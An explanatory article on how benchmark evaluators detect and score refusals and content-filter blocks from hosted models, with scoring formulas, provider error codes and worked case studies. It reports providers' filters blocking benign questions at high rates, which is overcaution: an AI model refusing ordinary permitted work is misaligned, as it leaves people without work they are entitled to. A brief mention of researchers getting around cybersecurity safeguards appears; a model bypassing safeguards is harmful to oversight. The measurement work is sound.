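# Scoring refusals and content-filter blocks in benchmarks of closed-source AI models

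## What happens when a hosted model does not answer a test question?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which evaluators test AI models. In the simplest kind, every question has a known correct answer, and a program checks the model's replies against the key to calculate accuracy, the share of questions the model got right. This calculation assumes that every question gets an answer, but many of the strongest models of 2026 leave some questions unanswered, either because the model declines or because a safety filter around it stops the exchange. The evaluator then has to decide how to score the missing answers, and two evaluators who score them differently can publish different results for the same model on the same test.

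The problem mostly affects hosted models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which outsiders can use only through the provider's service. The evaluator's program sends a question to the provider's API (application programming interface), and the provider runs the model on its own machines and returns a response. The provider also runs the filters, so the evaluator can turn off only those the provider allows. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any external filters.

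Those switches vary widely between providers. Google has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual material, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). According to Google's *Safety settings*, these are off by default from Gemini 2.5 onwards, but customers can't turn off a second set of protections. *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of what that second set covers. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets customers adjust its filters but requires special approval to remove them. Anthropic's classifiers are always on, but vetted security professionals can get a version that blocks less, so an evaluator who passes the vetting is testing a version that ordinary customers can't buy.

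### Four places where a request can stop

Take a harmless question, say a multiple-choice item from a toxicology exam, and follow it through.

A test question first passes through an input filter. The provider controls this filter, except for any settings it lets the customer change. An automated system rates the question for signs of harm and, if the rating crosses a threshold, blocks it before it reaches the main model. The main model then produces no answer, so the result does not depend on how well it can answer questions about toxins.

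If the question gets through to the model, the model may respond with a model-written refusal. The provider shapes this behaviour through training, but the model generates the refusal itself as ordinary prose, typically an apology and perhaps an offer to discuss something safer. The threshold for declining can differ between users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was trained to refuse a broader range of "dual-use" requests (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) from users flagged as potentially high risk.

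An answer can also be blocked after the model has started writing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for a safeguarded task, or when the main model produces something harmful. A classifier can check the text as it appears and stop it partway. In this case the model has received the question, but the evaluator may get only part of a reply.

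The last check is a filter on the finished text. The model has already answered in full, perhaps correctly, but the provider withholds the answer. On Google's cloud service, the filter leaves the text field empty and gives the model no feedback, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

The stops at the input, in mid-answer and on the finished text are all provider blocks, imposed by a filter or classifier around the model. Such blocks can hide what the underlying model is able to do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on tests of offensive hacking with blocking switched on, the model made no progress. Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, had in Anthropic's words "the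 strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world".

### What the evaluator receives

A blocked request to Claude returns the same status code as a successful one. Every web response carries such a code: 200 means success, the 400s mean a fault in the request, and the 500s mean a fault on the server. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a blocked request as a normal 200 response whose `stop_reason` field has the value "refusal". That word is a little confusing, since a classifier stopped the request. When Claude itself declines, the reply is standard text, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes, and the `stop_reason` field doesn't mark it as a refusal.

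The blocked response may be empty, or it may hold the beginning of an answer, which Anthropic tells developers to treat as incomplete and discard. It usually carries one of five category labels:

- "cyber", for help with malware or the exploitation of software flaws
- "bio", for dangerous laboratory methods and the like
- "frontier_llm", for work that could help build competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for requests that the model write out its internal reasoning
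- "general_harms", for the rest of the usage policy

The label can also be blank. For every category except reasoning extraction, Anthropic warns that benign or beneficial work can trigger it.

The reasoning extraction classifier could block a mathematics test with no sensitive content because of how the evaluator worded the instructions. Benchmark prompts often ask a model to think step by step before giving its final answer, and Anthropic's list of common triggers includes a "reasoning" or scratchpad section that the model fills in first, or a reasoning field in structured output. Text outside the prompt can also set off a block, which matters for tests in which the model works as an agent, opening documents and running searches itself. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 and 5.1 cover everything the model reads,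 including files and web search results.

Other providers report the same kind of event differently, and Google has two ways of reporting it. The table lists Google's two ways alongside those described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* and, as a Chinese example, *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* from Qwen Cloud, which sells access to Alibaba's Qwen models.

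| Service | Filter stops the question | Filter stops the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", no text | The same, sometimes with partial text |
| Google, Gemini API | Status 400, code `safety`, `prohibited_content`, `jailbreak` or `blocklist` | Status 400, code `safety` |
| Google, cloud service | A block reason such as `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | A finish reason such as `SAFETY` or `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, with the text removed |
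| Microsoft Azure | Status 400, code `content_filter` | Status 200, finish reason `content_filter`, sometimes with partial text |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Error code `cyber_policy` | The same error, which can arrive in mid-answer |
| Qwen Cloud | Status 400, code `data_inspection_failed` | The same code, usually with a different message |

These signals differ in how much an evaluator can learn from them. Google's `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` flag comes from a filter that customers can't configure, so it can appear even when the evaluator has turned off every adjustable filter. Google says it usually means child sexual abuse material, but there are also codes for "other" and for no specified reason. Qwen Cloud has separate messages for a blocked input and a blocked output, plus a third that covers either. Google's `safety` code also covers either. An evaluator who gets that code or Qwen Cloud's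 third message can't tell from it whether the model produced an answer.

If Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and only an error message in the response shows this. Azure can therefore block a question on one run and answer it on the next, with the same model and settings.

OpenAI's blocks can depend on an account's earlier requests. When suspicious-looking security traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the models concerned, and requests return the `cyber_policy` error. Customers under its zero-data-retention terms can also get that error for a single suspicious request. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that a high volume of risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests could trigger additional checks on every request from the account, whatever its subject. A benchmark of several hundred security questions could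 well look like that kind of traffic, so a block late in the run may be due more to the earlier questions than to the blocked question itself.

By late 2026 nearly all the leading hosted models have some form of this machinery around them, though what it blocks varies widely. Anthropic lists Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and its small, cheap model, Haiku 5.5, among the models with classifiers that can decline a request. OpenAI has run safety classifiers on requests since GPT-5 and applies further safeguards to API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it rated Critical, the top rating. Google's built-in protections cover every Gemini model. Microsoft filters all the models that Azure sells directly, except audio ones, and Qwen Cloud screens every request.

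### Four things that look like a refusal or a block

A "non-answer" is any result without a usable answer to the test question. Non-answers include refusals and blocks, as well as technical failures, answers cut off by a length limit, and answers the scoring program can't read.

A technical failure has nothing to do with the content of the question. For example, the server may be overloaded, or the evaluator may have sent too many requests in a minute. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, separates technical failures from filter blocks fairly clearly in its error list, *错误说明*. It uses status 429 for overload and rate limits, 500 for server faults, and 400 with the type `content_filter` for a request "considered high risk". But Kimi also returns 400 when a question is too long, so the status code alone doesn't identify a filter block. OpenAI's errors have been even harder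 to sort. A user's August 2025 post on its developer forum, *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, reproduces an error of type "invalid_request_error", which reads like a formatting mistake. Only the accompanying sentence shows that OpenAI had flagged the prompt under its usage policy.

A cut-off happens when a reply reaches the maximum length the request allows, measured in tokens, the short fragments in which a model writes text. Google marks this `MAX_TOKENS` and Azure marks it "length". A cut-off reply can look just like one that a classifier interrupted, since both end mid-sentence, but the evaluator set the length limit and can usually raise it.

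An answer is unreadable when the model has replied but the scoring program can't find an answer in the reply. For instance, the answer key lists a single letter, but the model has written a paragraph that never names one. A person reading the paragraph might see immediately which option the model meant.

"I don't know" is an answer, unlike a refusal or a content-filter block. The model received the question, nothing blocked its response, and the response states a lack of knowledge. But a refusal written by the model also arrives as ordinary text. "I can't say which toxin this is" could mean that the model can't identify the toxin or that it is declining to, and no status code distinguishes the two.

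### Why providers block harmless questions

The toxicology question from the exam would likely go unanswered because much of the knowledge is dual-use, which providers are fairly open about. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Live vaccines require researchers to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. A classifier that sees only the text of a request has little information to distinguish such work from similar but dangerous work, and people who mean harm will disguise their requests as ordinary research.

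Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are likely benign. Its classifier passes only requests that look very clearly safe, a practice that *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, it added an improved classifier that also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. As a result, some questions in an ordinary programming benchmark can be blocked.

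In biology, Anthropic went further and launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. In its testing, an August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. In a fallback, a less capable model answers the blocked request. The filter continued to block queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Anthropic uses "false positive" for blocks on content outside the area it means to protect. Professional toxicology is inside that area, so a block on the exam question might count as the classifier working properly, even if the question is harmless. Anthropic's billing rules are consistent with this reading. It charges for "bio" requests blocked before any output because, it says, it measures few false positives there, but it doesn't charge for "cyber" requests blocked at the same stage.

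Other providers give plainer explanations. OpenAI says it is still calibrating its cybersecurity systems, which may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. Google's adjustable filters on the Gemini API are based on the probability that content is unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be, so a mild sentence can score higher than a more harmful one.

A model's overall block rate is a poor guide to how often it will block a benchmark's questions. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average covered all uses of the model. Nearly all the questions in a biology test would have been of the kind Anthropic was blocking.

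### The choice left to the evaluator

*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) asked models to label jokes as harmful or safe. Google's Gemini models returned some empty responses because of content restrictions, and the researchers counted each one as a "harmful" label. The model therefore got a blocked joke right if it was harmful and wrong if it was safe.

In most tests of ability, an empty response, for example to a chemistry problem, doesn't correspond to any of the possible answers. The evaluator can count it as wrong, leave the question out of the score, accept an answer from a second model, or report the blocked questions separately.

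## What are the possible scoring rules, and how do their results differ?

An evaluator can work out nearly all of the competing scores from three counts. Let N be the number of questions in the test, B the number that the provider's filter blocked, and C the number the model answered correctly. The other N − B − C answers are wrong. (Assume for now that there are no other non-answers, such as failed connections, or that the evaluator has rerun those questions until they went through.) These counts give four figures:

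- Strict accuracy, C/N, counts every blocked question as wrong.
- Answered-only accuracy, C/(N − B), leaves the blocked questions out.
- Coverage, (N − B)/N, is the share of questions that got a usable answer.
- The score range runs from C/N to (C + B)/N. The bottom is strict accuracy, and the top is the score the model would have had if it had answered every blocked question correctly.

A hypothetical model, Birch, takes a test of 100 questions. The content filter blocks 20 of them, and Birch gets 60 of the others right and 20 wrong. Its strict accuracy is 60%, its answered-only accuracy is 75% (60/80), and its coverage is 80%. Its score range is 60% to 80%.

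### Strict accuracy is coverage times answered-only accuracy

Multiply coverage by answered-only accuracy and the N − B cancels out:

(N − B)/N × C/(N − B) = C/N

Birch's strict score is the share of questions that got past the filter multiplied by the model's accuracy on those questions, or 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Someone who sees only the 60% can't separate the two, because a model that answered all 100 questions and got 60 right would have the same score.

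Strict accuracy also can't be higher than coverage, so Birch would score only 80% even if all 80 of its answers were correct. On a test that the best models find easy, their strict ranking depends mostly on how much their filters block.

*EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, has an extreme example. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, and a connection failure stopped one more. On the remaining 14, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Its coverage was 2.3%, so its strict score couldn't have been higher than 2.3%. If all 585 blocked attempts counted as correct, the score would be nearly 100%. A range that wide gives almost no information about the model's ability. *EnigmaForge* describes any benchmark that scores refusals as failures as "running a hidden filter-survival axis through its leaderboard".

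Coverage doesn't show why the answers are missing, though. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 445 of the 600 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 answered 443. A filter blocked all 155 of Sonnet's missing answers, while connection failures caused all 157 of Kimi's.

The identity works for any rate, not only accuracy. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions and measured how often models declined to pick a wrong one. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, declined in 89.0% of its usable responses, slightly more often than GPT-5 at 88.4%. But only 76.9% of Qwen3-8B's responses were usable, so it declined in about 68% of all its responses. Kim and Jung warn readers to consider the decline rate together with the share of usable responses.

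### Comparing two models

Suppose a second invented model, Alder, takes the same test as Birch. No filter blocks it, and it answers all 100 questions, 64 of them correctly. Alder leads on strict accuracy, 64% to 60%, but Birch leads on answered-only accuracy, 75% to 64%.

The identity implies that the model with the lower answered-only accuracy has the higher strict accuracy if its advantage in coverage is proportionally larger than its disadvantage in answered-only accuracy. Alder's coverage is 1.25 times Birch's, while Birch's answered-only accuracy is only about 1.17 times Alder's, so Alder has the higher strict accuracy.

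The answered-only percentages cover different sets of questions. Birch's 75% comes from 80 questions and Alder's 64% from 100. The evaluator could rescore Alder on the 80 questions that Birch answered. If 62 of Alder's 64 correct answers were among them, Alder would score 77.5% and lead again. Because filters don't block questions at random, a model's answered-only accuracy may differ from what it would have scored on the full test without blocking. The two are equal only if the model would have done equally well on the blocked questions.

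The score range avoids that assumption, but it often doesn't show which model ranks higher. Alder's 64% falls inside Birch's range of 60% to 80%, so either model could be better. Birch would overtake Alder if it got at least 5 of its 20 blocked questions right. If Alder had scored 85%, it would have ranked higher however Birch did on those 20.

### CRADLE Bench: 14 blocked posts out of 600

Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) published one model's results both ways in *CRADLE BENCH*, with enough detail to trace where the difference comes from. They asked 15 models to identify signs of a mental health crisis in Reddit posts. Clinicians labelled the 600 test posts for seven types of crisis, including self-harm, rape and child abuse, and marked each as ongoing or past. Including "no crisis", there are 15 possible labels, and one post can have several.

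A Google filter that customers can't configure blocked 14 of the posts sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro and flagged them as `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`. The main results leave these posts out, and an appendix counts them as errors.

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of posts for which the model gives exactly the right set of labels. Gemini managed this for 458 posts:

- answered-only: 458/586 = 0.7816
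- strict: 458/600 = 0.7633
- upper limit: (458 + 14)/600 = 0.787

The answered-only score is much closer to the top of the range than to the bottom. If answered-only accuracy is a, the strict score is a × B/N lower and the upper limit is (1 − a) × B/N higher. The more accurate a model is on the questions it answers, the closer its answered-only score is to the upper limit.

The gap of 1.8 percentage points is enough to change Gemini's rank. Claude Sonnet 4 (0.8217) and GPT-5 (0.8183) would beat Gemini on exact match however it had labelled the 14 blocked posts. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, at 0.7650 (459 posts), falls inside Gemini's range. Gemini is 1.7 points ahead of it when the blocked posts are left out, but one post behind under the strict rule, which counts them as errors. Byun and colleagues write that all three closed-source models substantially outperform the open ones,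 but on exact match this isn't true of Gemini under the strict rule.

The other measures move by different amounts:

| Measure | Gemini, 586 answered posts | Gemini, all 600 posts | GPT-5, all 600 posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 0.7816 | 0.7633 | 0.8183 |
| Micro F1 | 0.8349 | 0.8223 | 0.8509 |
| Micro recall | 0.8844 | 0.8567 | 0.8731 |
| Macro recall | 0.9057 | 0.8724 | 0.8849 |

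Recall is the share of the clinicians' labels that the model found. Micro recall pools all 670 labels in the test. Macro recall is the plain average of recall on each of the 15 different labels, so a label with nine posts counts as much as one with 186. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the model's labels that were right. A blocked response contains no labels, so it adds no false alarms and precision stays the same. Micro F1 therefore falls less than micro recall, by less than half as much.

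Macro recall falls furthest, by 3.3 points, partly because the blocked posts had more labels than usual. The published recall for each label implies that the 14 blocked posts had 21 labels, or 1.5 each, compared with an average of 1.12 across the test. The filter therefore removed 2.3% of the posts but 3.1% of the labels.

The rest of the explanation is that 18 of the 21 labels were for past rape, past sexual harassment or past child abuse, all fairly small classes. Only 31 posts in the test had the label for past child abuse, and the filter blocked 5 of them. Gemini found 22 of the remaining 26, a recall of 0.846. Counting the blocked posts as misses lowers recall to 0.710 (22 of 31). The identity also holds for this label, but with coverage of 84% rather than the 97.7% for the whole test.

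A single block lowers the macro average more when the class is small. Nine posts were labeled as ongoing child abuse, and the filter blocked one of them. Counting that block as a miss reduced Gemini's recall on the label from 7/8 to 7/9, a fall of nearly 10 points. This lowered the macro average by about 0.65 points. The filter also blocked one of the 186 "no crisis" posts, which lowered the macro average by only about 0.03 points. Any average that gives rare classes equal weight is sensitive in this way, which matters most when those classes contain the content that filters are designed to block.

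The scoring rule also changes the order of the models. In the main results, Gemini has the highest macro and micro recall of any individual model, and Byun and colleagues single this out as its strength. When blocks are counted as errors, GPT-5 overtakes Gemini on both, and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.8701) overtakes it on micro recall. Gemini's macro recall could be anywhere from 0.872 to about 0.912. GPT-5's 0.885 falls within that range, so the test doesn't show which of the two is better at finding these posts.

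### Crediting a random guess

On a multiple-choice test, strict accuracy can put a model below chance. Blind guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, but a model whose provider blocks every question scores zero. One fix is to give each blocked question the expected score of a blind guess. With k options per question, the score becomes (C + B/k)/N, where C is the number of correct answers, B the number of blocked questions, and N the total number of questions.

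Under this rule, Birch scores (60 + 5)/100, or 65%, with four options, one point ahead of Alder. With ten options, Birch scores 62% and Alder leads. So the winner can depend on how many answer options each question has, which has nothing to do with either model.

An evaluator could instead have the scoring program pick a random option for each blocked question, but the fixed credit is better because it gives the same result on average without adding random variation. With 20 blocked four-option questions, random picks add a standard deviation of about two questions, enough to decide a close comparison such as this one.

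Exam boards have long used a version of this idea. On a test with k options per question, giving 1/k of a point for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer ranks candidates in the same order as giving nothing for a blank and subtracting 1/(k − 1) for a wrong answer. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point. Kim and Jung use that ratio in their main test, giving 4 points for a correct choice, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under their rule, a blind guess on a five-option question scores zero on average, the same as a blank. Their questions originally had ten options, and a blind guess on one of those would lose half a point on average.

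### Rules that put a non-answer above a wrong answer

Most well-known benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this teaches models to bluff, since a guess might earn a point and admitting uncertainty never will. To correct this, several scoring rules give a wrong answer a lower score than no answer.

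SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), which uses the same grades, defines "not attempted" as a reply that neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. An empty response from a filter fits that definition.

Evaluators use these grades to calculate "correct given attempted", which *OpenHuEval* (2025), a Hungarian benchmark with a similar scheme, writes as c/(c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. If blocks are the only non-attempts, this is the same as answered-only accuracy. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of correct given attempted and the share of all questions answered correctly. It simplifies to 2c/(N + c + i), where N is the total number of questions. This gives Birch 120/180, or about 67%, and Alder 64%.

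The choice of metric can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article about research by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points ahead on plain accuracy but far behind on correct given attempted, with 24% to the newer model's 46%.

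AA-Omniscience subtracts points for mistakes. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, had an AI agent generate 6,000 difficult factual questions from academic and industry sources, and told the models being tested to answer only if confident. Their index is

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

where p is the number of partly correct answers and a the number of abstentions. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one takes a point away, and an abstention or a partly correct answer does neither. The result runs from −100 to 100. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy in the first round, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36%, came top of the index because it made fewer mistakes. In later results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on accuracy, 56% to 55%, and lost on the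 index, 16 to 33.

A penalty of one point is arbitrary, and Kalai and colleagues propose letting the evaluator set it and tell the model. The instructions name a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so to get the best score, a model should answer when it is more than t confident and otherwise say that it doesn't know. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as does the version published in *Nature* in 2026.) At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary accuracy.

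Here are Alder and Birch under all of these rules, with the same 100 questions and the same answers throughout:

| Rule | Alder: 64 right, 36 wrong | Birch: 60 right, 20 wrong, 20 blocked | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict accuracy | 64% | 60% | Alder |
| Answered-only accuracy | 64% | 75% | Birch |
| Random-guess credit, four options | 64% | 65% | Birch |
| Random-guess credit, ten options | 64% | 62% | Alder |
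| SimpleQA F-score | 64% | 67% | Birch |
| AA-Omniscience index | 28 | 40 | Birch |
| Threshold of 0.75, block scores 0 | −44 | 0 | Birch |
| Threshold of 0.75, block counts as wrong | −44 | −60 | Alder |

### A block is not an "I don't know"

The SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and threshold rules are for models that are unsure of the answer. They make sense because a model's decision to abstain usually reflects its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, Google's open-weight Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%, even though no one had given it a threshold. When the researchers set one, the model abstained more often as the threshold went up.

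A provider block doesn't show how confident the model was. If the filter blocked the question at the input, the model never processed it. If the filter blocked a finished answer, that answer may have been correct and given with high confidence. The scoring incentive doesn't work either, because there is no reason for a filter that screens for dangerous biology to let more questions through when the penalty for mistakes is lower.

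If a block scores zero, the same as an honest "I don't know", it raises a model's score whenever the model's accuracy on the blocked questions would have been below the threshold t. This can happen even when most of the blocked answers would have been correct. Suppose Birch would have got 16 of its 20 blocked questions right. With a threshold of 0.9, those 20 answers would have earned 16 − 4 × 9 = −20 points, so the filter raises Birch's score by 20 points. With a threshold of 0.5, the same answers would have earned 12 points, so the filter lowers its score by 12.

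If wrong answers lose points and blocked ones score zero, a provider could, in extreme cases, get its model the best score by blocking the whole test. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with stated penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a model that always abstained would have beaten them. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their index, where a model that declined every question would have come 4th of 36. They note that this hardly matters in practice, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. But their point concerns models that abstain on their own, and a filter can push the share of questions attempted far lower, as it did for Fable 5.1 on EnigmaForge.

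The hallucination rate is even easier to distort. AA-Omniscience defines it as i/(p + i + a), the number of incorrect answers divided by the sum of partially correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Birch never abstains, so its rate on the questions it answered is 100%. Counting its 20 blocks as abstentions lowers the rate to 20/40, or 50%, which makes the model look far more likely to abstain when it lacks the answer than it is.

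This rate now affects a widely used ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Suppose Birch would have got 15 of its blocked questions right and 5 wrong. Without the filter, it would get 7.5 points from accuracy and none from the hallucination rate. With the filter, and with blocks graded as abstentions, it would get 6 and 2.5, a point more in total. Artificial Analysis says that questions blocked on every available service may lower a model's scores, though not materially, but under this grading such blocks could also raise the scores.

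One remedy is to give the zero only to a model that says it doesn't know. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the threshold rule, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A reply scores zero only if it is exactly "IDK", and an empty or cut-off reply counts as an error. This rule keeps a filter block from getting the score meant for admitting ignorance, but an empty reply caused by a filter loses as many points as a confident wrong answer, 0.85 at a threshold of 0.85.

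## How do evaluators detect a block, and what do their tools do with it?

The scores in the previous section all start from a count of blocked questions, which providers don't supply. Evaluators have to work it out from the responses, usually by reading the provider's status codes, searching replies for phrases such as "I can't", or having another model judge whether each reply is a refusal.

Detection errors barely affect strict accuracy, because a refusal that the evaluator overlooks counts as wrong anyway, but each one changes answered-only accuracy and coverage. Suppose this time that Birch, the invented model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong and 20 missing, wrote refusals for the 20 missing ones. If the evaluator mistakes 4 of these refusals for wrong answers, Birch's answered-only accuracy falls from 75% to 71% (60/84).

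### Reading the status code

If a provider marks its blocks with a code, that code is the best available evidence of a block because it comes from the system that did the blocking. But it doesn't help if the evaluator's program checks for the wrong code.

Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, had this problem with a closely related signal, the stop reason for replies that hit the length limit. Six models played a version of twenty questions against themselves. One copy of the model saw up to 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs and asked a second copy yes-or-no questions to find a secretly chosen one. Potash's program was supposed to discard cut-off replies, which it recognised by the stop reason `max_tokens`, Anthropic's spelling. Google writes `MAX_TOKENS`, so the program missed every cut-off reply from Gemini and played sentences from its unfinished reasoning as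 moves. One of these was "How many of those are there?", which is not a yes-or-no question.

The error affected 96 calls in 33 of Gemini's 68 games. Those 33 included the eight largest games, all of which Gemini lost. Potash fixed the check and reran Gemini at a lower reasoning setting so that it no longer ran out of room. In the rerun, Gemini won six of those eight games.

Blocks have more names than cut-offs do, and a program that checks for only some of them will treat the rest as ordinary replies or errors. Blocks in mid-answer are probably the worst case, because the scoring program may mistake something in the partial text for an answer. Potash's program now ignores case, checks every known spelling, and prints a warning when it meets a stop reason it doesn't recognise.

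An error code can mislead even when the program reads it correctly. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models a harmless task, estimating a probability from six reports, each either 0 or 1. OpenAI still rejected a few of the requests to GPT-6 Luna as possible violations of its usage policy, returning status 400 and the code `invalid_prompt`. That response looks like the error for a faulty request, and the team's rules were to stop the batch after such an error. Three batches stopped before the team reclassified the error as a refusal.

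The code also may not show which part of a prompt triggered the filter. In Potash's largest games the prompt ran to about 126,000 tokens, and two Chinese providers, Moonshot and Z.ai, rejected it with an error that applied to the whole prompt. Potash found the cause by bisection, splitting the set of paragraphs in half, resending them, and repeating the process on whichever part the filter still blocked. Finding the three paragraphs that triggered Moonshot's filter took 105 requests. They described a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual purged under Mao, and a Hong Kong activist. The paragraph about the activist also triggered Z.ai's filter. Potash then replaced the blocked paragraphs for the affected models only, so these models could play the remaining games on very slightly different material.

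### Searching for phrases

Model-written refusals carry no code, so the evaluator has to recognise them from the text. The cheapest way is a list of phrases. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, used a short one in a study of bias, in which three small open-weight models answered questions about people with mental health conditions. Their program flagged a reply as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it was shorter than 50 characters. (The length rule applied only to free text. On a multiple-choice test it would flag every correct one-letter answer.)

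In the first of two sets of 360 replies, the program flagged 67. Kashif and colleagues read all 67 and confirmed 63 as refusals, so about 6% of the flags were false alarms.

That is a good result, but it measures only false positives, because reading the flagged replies can't reveal refusals that the program never flagged. Such refusals are easy to miss. In the second set, Llama 3.1 wrote some of its refusals with a curly apostrophe in "can't", while the original pattern contained a straight one. Without a correction, the program would have found 71 refusals instead of 91, a miss rate of 22%. All 20 replies it would have missed concerned North Koreans, so the apostrophe would also have distorted the study's comparison between nationalities.

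Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, used much broader phrases. They put 15,000 recent Reddit questions to four open-weight models and removed replies containing wording such as "as an AI", "I'm not human" or "I don't have". This left 11,515 questions, or 76.8%. They say the removed questions typically asked about personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations, which is plausible for Reddit. But "I don't have" also matches usable answers such as "I don't have a favourite, but most people would say pizza". In describing the filter, they don't mention checking replies by hand, so we can't tell how many of the 3,485 lost questions had usable replies.

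A program that searches for "as an AI" could discard quite a few replies that answer the question. After Kashif and colleagues removed the refusals from their first set, 36 of the remaining 297 replies opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered. They recommend recording such replies as a third category, separate from both refusals and plain answers.

The 76.8% is also hard to interpret as a refusal rate. Krishnappa and colleagues had the same number of questions left for every model, which suggests they dropped a question for all four models if any one model's reply matched. In that case, the average share of matching replies per model could be anywhere from 5.8%, if only one model's reply matched on each dropped question, to 23.2%, if all four did.

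Agents need a stricter test, because an agent can write "I can't open that file" and then try another command. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested agents on computer security tasks. They counted a turn as a refusal if the provider returned `content_filter`, or if the agent used no tool in the turn and its text contained an apology, an expression of inability or a mention of policy. They standardised the characters before checking the text, which helps with problems like the curly apostrophe.

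A phrase list for inability can still confuse refusing with giving up. It might well match an agent that ends a long, honest attempt with "I was unable to find the answer". In one of the two tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 110 of 117 runs, and the detector labelled the other seven as refusals. Those labels may be correct, but an evaluator who used them to exclude refusals would give GPT-5.5 a score of 100%, so the seven transcripts are worth reading first.

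### Asking a judge model

A judge model reads the whole reply, so it should handle curly apostrophes and unexpected wording better than a list of phrases does. But it may not report refusals if it was set up to grade something else. Kashif and colleagues gave their 154 refusals to four judge models with instructions to look for bias, and the Llama judge identified the refusal itself as the problem in only 10 of them. This result doesn't measure the error rate of judges instructed to look for refusals.

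Judges also produce non-answers. The smallest judge in that study gave an unreadable verdict on two of the refusals. If the judge is a hosted model, its provider's filter may block it too, since it has to read the same sensitive question and perhaps a sensitive answer. A judge also can't tell whether an empty reply was caused by a filter or a server fault, because only the code the provider returns distinguishes them.

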